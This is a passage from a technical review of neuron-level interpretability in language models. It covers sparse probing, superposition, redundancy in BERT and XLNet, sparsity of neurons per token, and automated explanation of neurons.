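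Showing that the French neuron responds only to French is harder. It also responds to French names in non-French text, and many of the code neurons are inactive inside comments. The researchers call these neurons seemingly monosemantic but concede that they can't prove each one responds to a single feature, because a neuron might also respond to something too rare to appear in a random sample of text.

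### What a high score at k = 1 can hide

A neuron can pass the test for one property while mostly responding to another. Suppose a neuron activates on every token in a paper's title and on 1% of all other tokens. In a test set with 200 title tokens and 800 others, it activates on all 200 title tokens and 8 others, which gives an F1 score of 0.98. In ordinary text with 5 title tokens per 1,000, it activates on those 5 and about 10 others, so two thirds of its activations are on tokens outside titles.

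One neuron in the study scored above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles made up less than half of the tokens that activated it. Most of the rest were section headings, so it is better described as a heading neuron.

The probes for types of athlete also found neurons that respond more broadly. Most of the neurons that identified players of a particular sport, such as baseball, responded to any word connected with that sport. The one for ice hockey players appeared to be a neuron for Canada.

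Precision and recall can help detect such mismatches. Precision is the share of a probe's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of true cases it finds. A neuron with high recall and low precision may represent something broader than the label. For example, one neuron found with the label "passive verb" responded to all passive verbs but also to neighbouring prepositions and some other participles. High precision and low recall suggest something narrower, as with a neuron that responded to most verbs but not to passive ones. These measures only help if the test data includes the right negative examples. If it contains only baseball players and other athletes, researchers can't tell whether a neuron also responds to stadiums.

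Even if a neuron's label is well chosen, the model may not use the neuron. Gurnee's team removed single neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive, then asked the model to classify people by these facts. Removing the neurons had very little effect. The team suggests that an earlier layer may already have retrieved the fact, or that other neurons carry it too.

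### Compound words in early layers

The words "social" and "security" mean something different together than apart, but the model receives them as separate tokens. The researchers expected early layers to join such pairs. Because there are so many pairs, they also expected the model to represent each pair with a combination of neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

The probing experiments covered 21 two-word compounds, including "social security", "prime factors" and "blood pressure". The dataset for each compound had 2,000 short passages ending in the compound, 4,000 in which a different word followed the first word, and 4,000 in which a different word preceded the second. Many single neurons separated the compound from the other passages almost perfectly. In a broad sample of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the 70-million-parameter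 model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

For the phrase "social security", *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* added up the activations of three neurons in one layer. Each neuron also responded to many other phrases, some more strongly, but those phrases differed from neuron to neuron. Only "social security" activated all three, so the sum separated it from nearly everything else in the sample.

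Composition, in which simple features combine into a complex one, is a simpler way for a probe to score well with a few neurons, and it needs no superposition. A probe could add the activations of a neuron for "the previous word is social" and a neuron for "this word is security", then set a threshold that the sum exceeds only when both neurons are active. The recorded activations are evidence against this explanation here, since each of the three neurons was mostly inactive when only one of the two words was present.

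Composition is harder to rule out in other cases. If a model has one neuron for each kind of athlete, a probe for athletes in general needs several neurons, but only one of them is active at a time, which distinguishes this arrangement from superposition. A probe for living female footballers may need a neuron for each of the three properties, and all three are active together, as they would be in superposition.

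A third possibility is that the features don't line up with the neurons, even though there are enough neurons for all of them. Gurnee's team reply that single neurons predicted the compounds better than random mixtures of neurons did, so the neuron axes are meaningful, and that a language contains far more phrases and names than a model has neurons. The second reply is an argument from plausibility, but later figures support it. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) counted 11,614 two-word phrases that were suitable for probing and occur at least 3,000 times in a billion tokens of web text, more than the 8,192 neurons in a layer of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Nobody has shown that the model represents each of those phrases separately, but it would benefit from recognising many of them.

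The weights provide further, weaker evidence. Suppose a network stores $n$ features, only one of which can be present at a time, as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius $\alpha$. A detector for one feature has weights of length $\alpha$ and a bias $b$. It should output 1 for its own feature and 0 for the next one on the circle, so

$$\alpha^2 + b = 1, \qquad \alpha^2 \cos(2\pi/n) + b = 0$$

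As the number of features rises from 8 to 100, $\alpha$ rises from 1.8 to 22.5 and $b$ falls from −2.4 to −506. Packing in more features therefore takes larger weights and a more negative bias, and the researchers found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the layers. A forum post presenting *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* concludes that early layers use substantially more superposition, while the paper uses the more careful "suggest". The careful wording is right because the construction has one detector per feature, which an MLP layer with too few neurons can't have, and because something else could produce the same weights.

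Shared words may also inflate apparent superposition. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, point out that a neuron active for both a lender and a riverside may simply respond to the word "bank". In models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations overlapped more for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. Shared words can't explain why a neuron responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", but a count of a neuron's unrelated phrases should leave out those that share a word.

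### Larger models

To study the effect of size, the researchers reduced $k$ from 256 to 1 in each of the seven models. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons for the same performance, but the features followed different patterns:

- Programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated, and some gained a dedicated neuron only in larger models.
- Parts of speech and compound words hardly changed.
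- Some of the simplest features of the text were more concentrated in the smallest models.

Gurnee's team explain the first two patterns by the order in which models learn features. Even a small model learns the most useful ones, such as parts of speech, and a larger one adds rarer ones. They explain the third pattern by splitting, where a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals and a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe for words in capitals then needs more neurons in the larger model, even though that model's representation is more detailed.

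Part of the average trend across model sizes may come from how the results were selected. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports the best layer for each model, and the largest model has more chances of a lucky match because it has 32 layers of 16,384 neurons, while the smallest has 6 layers of 2,048. The random baseline doesn't correct for this because it uses $k$ random mixtures of neurons rather than the best $k$ out of thousands.

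Sparse probing failed altogether for two kinds of feature: word prefixes and suffixes, which the token's own vector already identifies, and whether a factual statement is false. Probes for falsehood kept improving until they used about 1,024 neurons, when they reached 90% accuracy in the best layer. The researchers suspect that even these probes detected the effect of an unexpected word on the model rather than falsehood.

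### Comparison with elastic-net and Gaussian probing

Sparse probing follows the same basic steps as the methods that Dalvi et al. and Torroba Hennigen et al. had used on translation models and BERT, though the details differ. Each method starts with labelled text and ends with a test on new text.

| | Elastic-net probing | Gaussian probing | Sparse probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Hidden-state dimension | Hidden-state dimension | MLP neuron |
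| First applied to | LSTM translation and language models | fastText and multilingual BERT | Pythia decoder models |
| Selection | Weights of one penalised classifier | Greedy search, one neuron at a time | Several methods, then retraining |
| Limit on neurons | A penalty that favours few | Fixed set size | Fixed $k$ |
| Labels | All values of a property together | All values of a property together | One yes-or-no feature at a time |
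| Main measure | Accuracy | Share of uncertainty removed | F1 |

The Gaussian method already searched for the best set of neurons of a given size, so the hard limit on the number of neurons is new only relative to the elastic net. Adaptive thresholding is even closer to the older work because each round uses the weights of an elastic-net classifier.

A more practical difference is how the methods handle class imbalance. A classifier that learns all parts of speech together can do poorly on a rare tag without losing much overall accuracy. Gurnee's team gave the positive and negative examples equal total weight in training, so the few positive examples of a rare feature still mattered. Equal weighting also makes a probe more likely to predict that a feature is present, which raises recall but lowers precision.

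The change of unit, from dimensions of BERT's hidden states to MLP neurons, affects the conclusions most. The team chose MLP neurons because their activations have a privileged basis, which makes a count of neurons easier to justify than it is in BERT's hidden states.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* builds on this earlier research. It credits the difference in averages to Antverg and Belinkov and the use of L1 weights to Dalvi and colleagues, and it places sparse probing in a family of methods that includes the Gaussian probe. It presents only adaptive thresholding and optimal sparse probing as new. It also argues that provably optimal sets help with Antverg and Belinkov's complaint that studies confused the quality of a ranking with the quality of a probe. This argument is partly right, because a proof of optimality rules out a poor search as the reason for a low score, but the set is still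 optimal only for the probe that selected it.

### Sparse probing in 2025 and 2026

Gao and colleagues extended sparse probing from MLP neurons to sparse autoencoders in 2024, as *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes. It has since become a standard way to compare the two.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, assembled 113 yes-or-no datasets and looked at the single autoencoder feature that best predicted each label. They measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A feature that responds to strings of numbers identified headlines from the Obama presidency with an AUC of 0.78. Another distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82, apparently because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop.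 A third detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, which fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. A probe with $k = 1$ can mislead in the same ways when it selects an MLP neuron instead of an autoencoder feature.

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, ran sparse probes on a middle layer of two trained models and on versions of them with random weights. In Gemma-2-2B, the probes scored 0.827 with MLP neurons, 0.846 with a sparse autoencoder and 0.798 with the random network. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.876, 0.879 and 0.837. The random network's activations still depend on which words are in the text, which evidently accounts for most of the score. Ye and colleagues conclude that probes can pick up unintended signals in the datasets. Since neurons and autoencoders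 both beat the random network by only 0.03 to 0.05, these results are weak evidence for ranking one above the other.

Shabalin and Piotrowski used the same 113 tasks to compare neurons with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using a few active features from a large dictionary. With $k = 1$, neurons did at least as well as transcoders in all eight models. The gap was smallest in Llama 3.1 8B (0.856 for neurons against 0.845 for transcoders) and largest in Gemma 2 2B (0.851 against 0.780). Arora and colleagues had also found neurons competitive with learned dictionaries, though they traced circuits rather than probing.

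Transcoders did better at recognising two-word phrases, so Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the compound-word experiment with 1,500 phrases. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron averaged between 0.85 and 0.89, depending on the layer, and eight neurons together averaged at least 0.98. A single transcoder feature averaged at least 0.96. They then checked whether the text that most strongly activated the chosen feature or neuron contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the phrases with transcoder features and for none with neurons.

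They take this as a warning that a probe can score well with a neuron that doesn't represent the concept. The check is strict, though. The neurons that Gurnee's team added together for "social security" would also fail it, because other phrases activate them more strongly. The check does show that Gemma 3 4B has no dedicated neurons for these phrases, at least among the neurons the probes selected. By contrast, in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model that has many small MLPs in each layer and uses only a few of them for any token, the selected neuron passed the check for 20.1% of the phrases.

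## Redundancy and how many neurons hold a property

A property has a focused encoding if it can be read from a few neurons, and a distributed encoding if reading it takes many. Whether BERT's encoding of grammar is focused or distributed therefore depends on how many neurons are needed, and the QCRI group published several counts between 2020 and 2023. These counts are harder to interpret than they look because BERT stores much of its information redundantly.

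### How many dimensions each task takes

In 2020, Durrani and colleagues examined BERT, XLNet (a transformer of the same size trained to predict words in shuffled order), the LSTM-based ELMo, and T-ELMo, a transformer version of ELMo. They joined each word's vectors from all layers into one. BERT base has 12 layers plus an embedding layer, which supplies each token's starting vector, so each word has 13 × 768 = 9,984 dimensions. They trained an elastic-net classifier on all the dimensions and ranked them by the classifier's weights. They then retrained on the top 1%, 2% and so on, until accuracy came within 0.5 percentage points of the full classifier's.

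Two of the four tasks, part-of-speech and semantic tagging, mostly concern single words. Chunking marks where phrases begin and continue. CCG supertagging gives each word a tag describing how it combines with its neighbours. For instance, a transitive verb takes an object on its right and a subject on its left. Assigning these tags is almost equivalent to parsing the sentence.

| Task | BERT (9,984) | XLNet (9,984) | T-ELMo (7,168) | ELMo (3,072) |
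|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 | 400 | 430 | 368 |
| Semantic tags | 400 | 400 | 716 | 307 |
| Chunking | 1,000 | 1,000 | 860 | 983 |
| CCG supertags | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,365 | 1,014 |

Syntax takes more dimensions than word-level properties in every model. Model size matters surprisingly little. ELMo has less than a third of BERT's dimensions but needs a similar number for most tasks. Part of the difference between tasks probably comes from the number of labels, since the ranking collects top neurons for every label and CCG tagging has far more labels than part-of-speech tagging.

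The counts also depend heavily on how much accuracy loss is allowed. For CCG supertags in BERT, the count fell from 1,500 dimensions to 698 when Durrani and colleagues allowed a loss of 2 points. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, required 97% of the full accuracy and needed only 330. For chunking, the corresponding figures are 1,000, 600 and 750. Chunking needs fewer dimensions than CCG supertagging by the strictest standard but more than twice as many by the loosest, although the 2020 study also used different penalties. These counts are more suitable for rough comparisons than for statements such as "BERT encodes syntax in 1,500 neurons".

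### Which layers they come from

In XLNet and T-ELMo, the top dimensions for parts of speech come mostly from the lower layers, while those for CCG supertags come mostly from the final layers. BERT's top dimensions are spread over all layers, but they also shift towards higher layers as the task becomes more syntactic. In their 2023 extension, Durrani and colleagues added RoBERTa, a variant of BERT trained differently, and a simpler task, predicting a word's suffix. The dimensions for suffixes come mainly from the first two layers, which the researchers suggest reassemble words that the tokenizer has split.

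Here, one classifier is trained on all layers at once, so a layer gets credit only for information that the classifier can't get more easily from another layer. This gives a sharper comparison than earlier studies, which trained a separate classifier on each layer, but it also makes the result sensitive to near-copies. If a coordinate hardly changes between layers 3 and 4, the classifier can use either, and a small difference in scale may decide which one ranks high. In their survey, Sajjad and colleagues warn that the variance of neurons differs strikingly across layers, which especially affects linear classifiers. They recommend first rescaling every neuron to the same mean and spread.

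Labels within a task also differ in how many dimensions they need. Interjections and the word "to" take few dimensions in all the models, while plural proper nouns and the beginnings of verb phrases take many. In the 2023 study, determiners and numbers needed as few as ten. This pattern matches the contrast between closed and open word classes in LSTM translation models, and it also appears in multilingual BERT for English, German and French. German needed many more dimensions than the other two languages for syntactic relations, which Durrani and colleagues attribute to its word order and long compounds.

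XLNet uses about as many dimensions as BERT for a whole task but fewer for each label. Its labels must therefore share fewer dimensions, and the researchers describe its neurons as more exclusive to single properties. If this holds up, one property would be easier to isolate in XLNet than in BERT.

### Other sets do almost as well

A small sufficient set suggests a focused encoding only if the remaining neurons do badly. The 2023 study tested this by retraining classifiers on equally large sets chosen at random or from the bottom of the ranking. Accuracy is in per cent:

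| Task and model | Share kept | All | Top | Random | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, BERT | 5% | 96.16 | 95.92 | 94.12 | 93.20 |
| Part of speech, XLNet | 5% | 96.19 | 96.49 | 95.19 | 91.20 |
| Semantic tags, BERT | 5% | 92.11 | 92.18 | 90.01 | 90.00 |
| Chunking, BERT | 10% | 95.09 | 94.99 | 92.57 | 91.60 |
| English part of speech, multilingual BERT | 5% | 94.48 | 94.60 | 94.55 | 94.48 |
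| English syntactic relations, multilingual BERT | 15% | 91.50 | 91.52 | 91.10 | 88.00 |

In multilingual BERT, the 5% of dimensions that ranked lowest for English parts of speech predict them as well as the whole network does. The network can be divided into 20 separate sets of that size, and most of them would probably work. Durrani and colleagues conclude that many subsets of dimensions hold the same information.

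Accuracy is much lower without retraining, as it was for the translation models. When the 2020 study kept a random 20% of BERT's dimensions and set the rest to zero, the existing part-of-speech classifier was right on only 28% of words. A new classifier trained on a random 5% of the dimensions was right on 94%.

Exact copies of neurons could produce this result. So could a property that lies along a direction with small components on nearly all of a layer's coordinates, because a classifier could then combine the weak signals from any few hundred of them. The second explanation is quite likely because BERT's coordinates are at most weakly privileged, and it would make "distributed" a better description than "copied". Word identity also helps a classifier trained on any of the sets, as it did in the translation models.

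### Clustering neurons that behave alike

Dalvi and colleagues looked for redundancy in BERT and XLNet without reference to any task, which they call general redundancy. They ran about 44,000 tokens of news text through each model, correlated every hidden-state dimension with every other, and turned the correlation $\rho$ into a distance:

$$d(x, y) = 1 - |\rho(x, y)|$$

They then merged the dimensions into clusters step by step. At each step, the algorithm joins the two clusters $P$ and $Q$ with the smallest average distance between their members,

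$$D(P, Q) = \frac{1}{|P|\,|Q|} \sum_{x \in P} \sum_{y \in Q} d(x, y)$$

and it stops when no pair of clusters is closer than a threshold $c$. They kept one randomly chosen dimension from each cluster and trained classifiers on those alone.

Take four neurons with these made-up correlations:

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| C | | | 0.6 |

A and B merge first because they are closest, at a distance of 0.1 when the sign is ignored. The distance from this pair to C is the average of 0.6 and 0.5, or 0.55, and the distance to D is 0.75. C and D are 0.4 apart, so they merge next. The average of the four distances between the two pairs is (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.65.

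With a threshold of 0.3, only A and B share a cluster, so keeping one neuron per cluster leaves three. With 0.5, two remain. With 0.7, all four neurons fall into one cluster, and the one that is kept might be D. But D's correlation with A is 0.2, so D accounts for only 4% of A's variance and is not a copy of it.

In the study's best-known result, which uses a threshold of 0.7, Dalvi and colleagues dropped 85% of BERT's dimensions and 92% of XLNet's without lowering average accuracy over 11 tasks. They describe the dropped dimensions as redundant, but as the example shows, a threshold of 0.7 lets clusters merge when their members correlate at only about 0.3 on average. The result therefore shows that classifiers can do without most of the dimensions, not that 85% of them duplicate another one. Because random sets of dimensions also do well in BERT, measuring how much the clustering contributes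 would require a comparison with a random set of the same size.

Much of this redundancy also comes from counting the same residual stream 13 times. Each transformer layer adds to the stream, so coordinate 17 after layer 5 is usually close to coordinate 17 after layer 6. With a stricter threshold of 0.3, about 95% of the clusters stayed within one layer or two adjacent ones. The 15% of dimensions that remain in BERT at 0.7 amount to about 1,500, the width of two layers, and the 8% that remain in XLNet amount to about 800, slightly more than the 768 in one layer. The figures of 85% and 92% are therefore weaker evidence of redundancy within any one layer than they seem.

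### From redundancy to a smaller classifier

Task-specific redundancy is broader because it also includes neurons that are irrelevant to the task. Using the classifier ranking, Dalvi and colleagues found that between 280 and 750 dimensions gave 97% of the full accuracy on the four word-level tasks. They therefore claim that at least 92% of neurons are redundant for a given task.

Tasks that classify whole sentences needed between 10 and 400 neurons. Ten BERT neurons were enough to judge whether two questions on the website Quora mean the same thing. The researchers suggest that word-level tasks need more neurons because the model has to store something about every word, whereas for sentences it forms a few high-level features. Their set-up favours low counts for sentence tasks, because they first fine-tuned the model on each task and then read the vector of a special token that stands for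 the whole sentence. Fine-tuning had already trained the model to put the answer in that vector, and most of these tasks have only two or three possible answers.

They combined their findings into a procedure for cheaper classifiers:

1. Find the lowest layer whose classifier comes within 1% of one trained on all layers, and run the model only up to that layer.
2. Cluster the dimensions of the layers that remain and keep one from each cluster.
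3. Rank the survivors with a classifier and keep the smallest set that costs at most another 1%.

For part-of-speech tagging with BERT, the first step keeps only the embedding layer and two others, which have 2,304 dimensions in total, and reduces the parameters in use from 110 million to 37 million. The other two steps reduce the dimensions to 300. Accuracy falls from 95.2% to 93.9%. On average, stopping early made BERT 2.8 times as fast and XLNet 6.2 times as fast on word-level tasks, but only 1.1 and 1.6 times as fast on sentence tasks, which need the upper layers. Nearly all of the speedup in the language model itself comes from skipping layers. Dropping dimensions within a layer speeds up only the classifier, because the language model still has to compute them.

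### What fine-tuning changes

In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on six sentence-level tasks, then probed them for grammar again. BERT kept all its grammatical information up to layer 9. In the other two models, accuracy began to fall around layer 5, and in the upper layers it dropped by more than 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet. Grammatical information declined most after fine-tuning on sentiment or question answering, and only a little after fine-tuning on paraphrase detection.

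The top 5% of dimensions predicted parts of speech almost as well as before, but in two of the models the bottom 5% often did not. These are the bottom sets' accuracies from the 2023 study, in per cent:

| Model fine-tuned on | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.2 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| Paraphrases | 93.1 | 91.1 | 78.8 |
| Inference between sentences | 93.0 | 84.9 | 41.1 |
| Sentiment | 93.4 | 60.4 | 35.2 |
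| Question answering | 93.5 | 84.3 | 10.4 |

Durrani and colleagues conclude that grammar becomes less redundant and more localised in RoBERTa and XLNet, while it stays redundant in BERT. The layer results suggest a more specific explanation, that fine-tuning overwrites grammar in the upper layers. The lowest-ranked dimensions would then come from those layers and score badly, even if the lower layers were as redundant as before. Retraining the classifier on random sets of dimensions from the lower layers would distinguish these explanations. The 10.4% is also suspiciously low. Giving every word the most common tag would probably do better, so that classifier may have failed to learn.

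The results of removing whole layers are consistent with these findings. On natural language inference, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 84.4% without its top six layers and to 61.6% without its bottom six. Removing BERT's bottom six layers reduced accuracy less, from 84.0% to 78.4%. The researchers attribute RoBERTa's larger loss to the grammar stored in its lower layers, but those layers also have other functions.

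The group's papers reach different conclusions about which model is more redundant because they measured different things. The 2020 study of redundancy concludes that it is XLNet, since more of XLNet's dimensions can be removed before average accuracy over many tasks falls. The 2021 study concludes that it is BERT, since BERT's lowest-ranked dimensions hold more grammatical information than XLNet's, even before fine-tuning. Calling a model "redundant" therefore has a definite meaning only when the purpose is stated.

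More recently, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the MLP neurons of fine-tuned decoder models with the same neurons in the base models and found evidence that the new behaviour reused functions from pretraining.

### Why redundancy complicates claims about one neuron

Suppose four neurons each output 1 for a plural noun and 0 for other words, and a later layer treats a word as plural if their sum is above 0.5. Any one of the four is sufficient on its own. A ranking with a strong L1 penalty may well select just one of them, and a researcher might then report that the network has a plural neuron, which is true but leaves out the other three.

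Ablation misleads in the opposite direction. Removing any one of the four neurons leaves a sum of 3 for plural nouns and changes nothing, so testing them one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. Removing three still changes nothing, but removing all four destroys the distinction. A neuron's importance thus depends on which others remain, and the network can need a group of neurons even when removing any single member has no effect.

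Testing every group of neurons would solve the problem, but there are too many groups. BERT's 9,984 dimensions form about 50 million pairs and 166 billion sets of three. Sajjad and colleagues note that finding the right group by ablation is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Researchers therefore use approximations, such as clustering similar neurons and removing each cluster together, but these can miss groups of dissimilar neurons.

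The survey distinguishes focused neurons, which each represent a concept alone, from group neurons, which represent one in combination. It concludes from the evidence up to 2022 that linguistic information is "distributed and redundantly present in the network", although one can extract a small set of neurons for any concept, and some concepts need fewer than others. It attributes part of the redundancy to dropout, a training technique that switches off random units so that the network can't rely on any single one. One study it cites found neurons specialised in word frequency in word vectors trained without dropout, but the information was spread more redundantly in those trained with it.

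This conclusion fits the retraining results well. However, its two halves are easy to quote separately, and on its own "a small set of neurons suffices" can be mistaken for a finding about those particular neurons, when it mostly shows that many different sets would suffice.

Direct interventions on newer decoder models show a similar pattern for facts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so individual neurons can still be interpretable when a fact is spread over many of them.

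### Counting neurons per token

In 2026, Tigges and colleagues studied how many MLP neurons a model needs for a single prediction. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each token, and next-token loss rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that the neurons are already functionally sparse, meaning that a few strong activations account for most of the neurons' effect on the model's predictions.

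A rise of 2.9% is small but not negligible. For a model with a loss of 2.0, it would raise the loss to 2.058, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 6% on (geometric) average. Zeroing activations that are already weak is also a mild intervention. But activation strength is a crude guide to importance, because a neuron with a weak activation and a large output vector can add more to the residual stream than one with a strong activation and a small vector. With a better selection rule, even fewer neurons might be enough.

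A reply appeared on LessWrong 18 days later. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* by inneratom-ai (2026) points out that all of Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model, and that they leave out part of it. Each token in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B passes through a few experts that a router selects for it and through one shared expert that is always on. Goodfire kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the selected experts of each layer and left the shared expert untouched. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. The figures fit a shared expert of 512 neurons:

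$$\frac{320 + 512}{4096 + 512} \approx 18\%$$

This somewhat overstates how many neurons are needed, since the shared expert has weak activations too. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough for the same loss. The correction raises Goodfire's number by half but largely doesn't change its conclusion about this model.

Most of the reply concerns model size, covering 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Of these, 17 are dense, meaning every token uses every MLP neuron. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about twentyfold.

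| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Within every family, the share of neurons fell as the models grew, but the number rose. The increases aren't comparable between families, because Gemma's largest model is 100 times the size of its smallest, while Granite's is only four times the size. Dravid and colleagues also found a falling share and a rising number for neurons that match across training runs.

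The falling share is encouraging for researchers who want to know whether a typical neuron is usually idle and only occasionally strongly active. The number matters for those who want to read everything that contributes to one prediction, and 286,000 neurons are far too many to inspect by hand. That figure is for preserving the model's predictions in general, but explaining one particular behaviour may take far fewer.

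The reply also questions whether expert neurons are representative. In two other mixture-of-experts models, these neurons looked highly selective because, among the tokens the router sent to them, their strongest activations fell on few distinct ones. Grouping those tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those two models comes from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai did not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

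### Classifier features and next-token loss

The shares of neurons reported as removable, 85% in BERT, 92% in XLNet and 92.2% in Qwen, are hardly comparable because the experiments removed neurons at different points. In the BERT and XLNet studies, the researchers removed dimensions only from the input to a separate classifier, so the full language model still computed every dimension that was kept. They then retrained the classifier, which could therefore find the same information wherever it remained. In the Qwen experiment, the researchers removed neurons inside the model, which changed the input to later layers, and they retrained nothing.

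A classifier uses the same 400 dimensions for every word, whereas the strongest 8% of Qwen's expert neurons change from token to token, so a neuron that is superfluous for one word may be essential for the next. If each token used a different 8% of the neurons, 13 tokens would be enough to involve all of them, so a network can be sparse on each token without having any superfluous neurons.

Finally, the classifiers had to recover a few dozen or a few hundred labels, while next-token loss depends on everything that helps to predict text. A low neuron count for parts of speech means that this one property is easy to read from the activations, whereas a low count for loss means that few neurons are contributing much to the prediction at that moment and doesn't show what any of them represents.

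Antverg and Belinkov's experiment with multilingual BERT is the closest thing to a test of redundancy inside BERT itself. The model's output usually stayed the same until they had zeroed 200 to 400 of a layer's 768 dimensions, which is a large share but far less than the 95% that a retrained classifier can do without.

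## Describing a neuron from the text that activates it

The usual way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run a large amount of text through the network, collect the passages that activate the neuron most, and look for something they share. The coloured text of Karpathy and colleagues and the top-word lists of Dalvi and colleagues are early examples. Naming a neuron from such a display takes judgement. For instance, nine of the top ten words for the translation model's neuron 1925 are months, and the other is "presidential". Calling it a month neuron treats "presidential" as noise, and ten words from one corpus can't show whether that is right.

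### BERT neurons whose meaning changed with the corpus

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports that many BERT neurons seemed to have clear meanings, but that these meanings did not hold when the researchers switched to other text. They used 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they took the last layer's hidden-state vector for the special token that represents the whole sentence, and treated each of its 768 dimensions as a neuron.

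On Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they began with a date. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each of the three sets suggests a plausible name for the neuron, but the names are unrelated.

To measure how common this is, two researchers judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top activations or a random draw.

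| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top activations of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top activations along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The sample is small, but the gap between 80% and 14% is too large for imagined patterns to explain, so the top sentences do have something in common. But random directions produced patterns just as often, so finding a pattern is not evidence that a neuron is a special unit. Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

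Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the changes of meaning partly to the narrow range of English that each collection covers. A linear classifier could usually identify which collection a sentence came from using its vector. Activation levels also differed between collections. The ranges of a neuron's top ten activations in two collections overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top sentence from one collection activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other, so a top sentence in one collection may be unremarkable in a broader corpus.

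This explains why the patterns differ. To explain why there are patterns at all, the researchers point to BERT's tendency to place similar sentences close together. Because of this, the far end of almost any direction in BERT's space will contain a cluster of similar sentences. Similarly, the ten northernmost towns in a country may all be fishing ports because neighbouring towns tend to be alike, but "north" doesn't mean fishing, and in another country the northernmost towns may all have mines. A score for how closely the top sentences resembled their own nearest neighbours averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference supports the explanation, but both averages are small for a score that can go up to 1, so they don't establish that clustering accounts for most of the patterns.

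The people judging the sentences also contributed. One found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

Some BERT neurons do track something consistent across collections of text. The researchers sorted each collection's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted common words in each group. For about 1.6% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more frequent as activation rose in all four collections, or steadily less frequent in all four. If the order of the groups were random, this would happen in about one in 100 million pairs. The words were mostly very common, such as "can", "is" and "are", and nobody would have noticed these patterns by reading the ten sentences that activated a neuron most.

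In circuits research, Shone and Dunlap list this warning among the reasons the field moved away from neurons. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the warning, also co-authored *Toy Models of Superposition*. Only part of the warning applies to MLP neurons. An MLP neuron, like any unit, can look different in a different corpus. But the finding that neurons were no better than random directions concerns BERT's residual stream, and MLP neurons in Pythia did better than random mixtures.

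### Explaining GPT-2's neurons with GPT-4

Reading top passages by hand is slow, and GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 307,200 MLP neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to GPT-4. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the procedure:

1. **Explain.** Run 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and take the 20 that activate the neuron most. Show them to GPT-4 with the activation on each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
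2. **Simulate.** Give GPT-4 only the description and a new text, and have it guess the neuron's activation on every token.
3. **Score.** Compute the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

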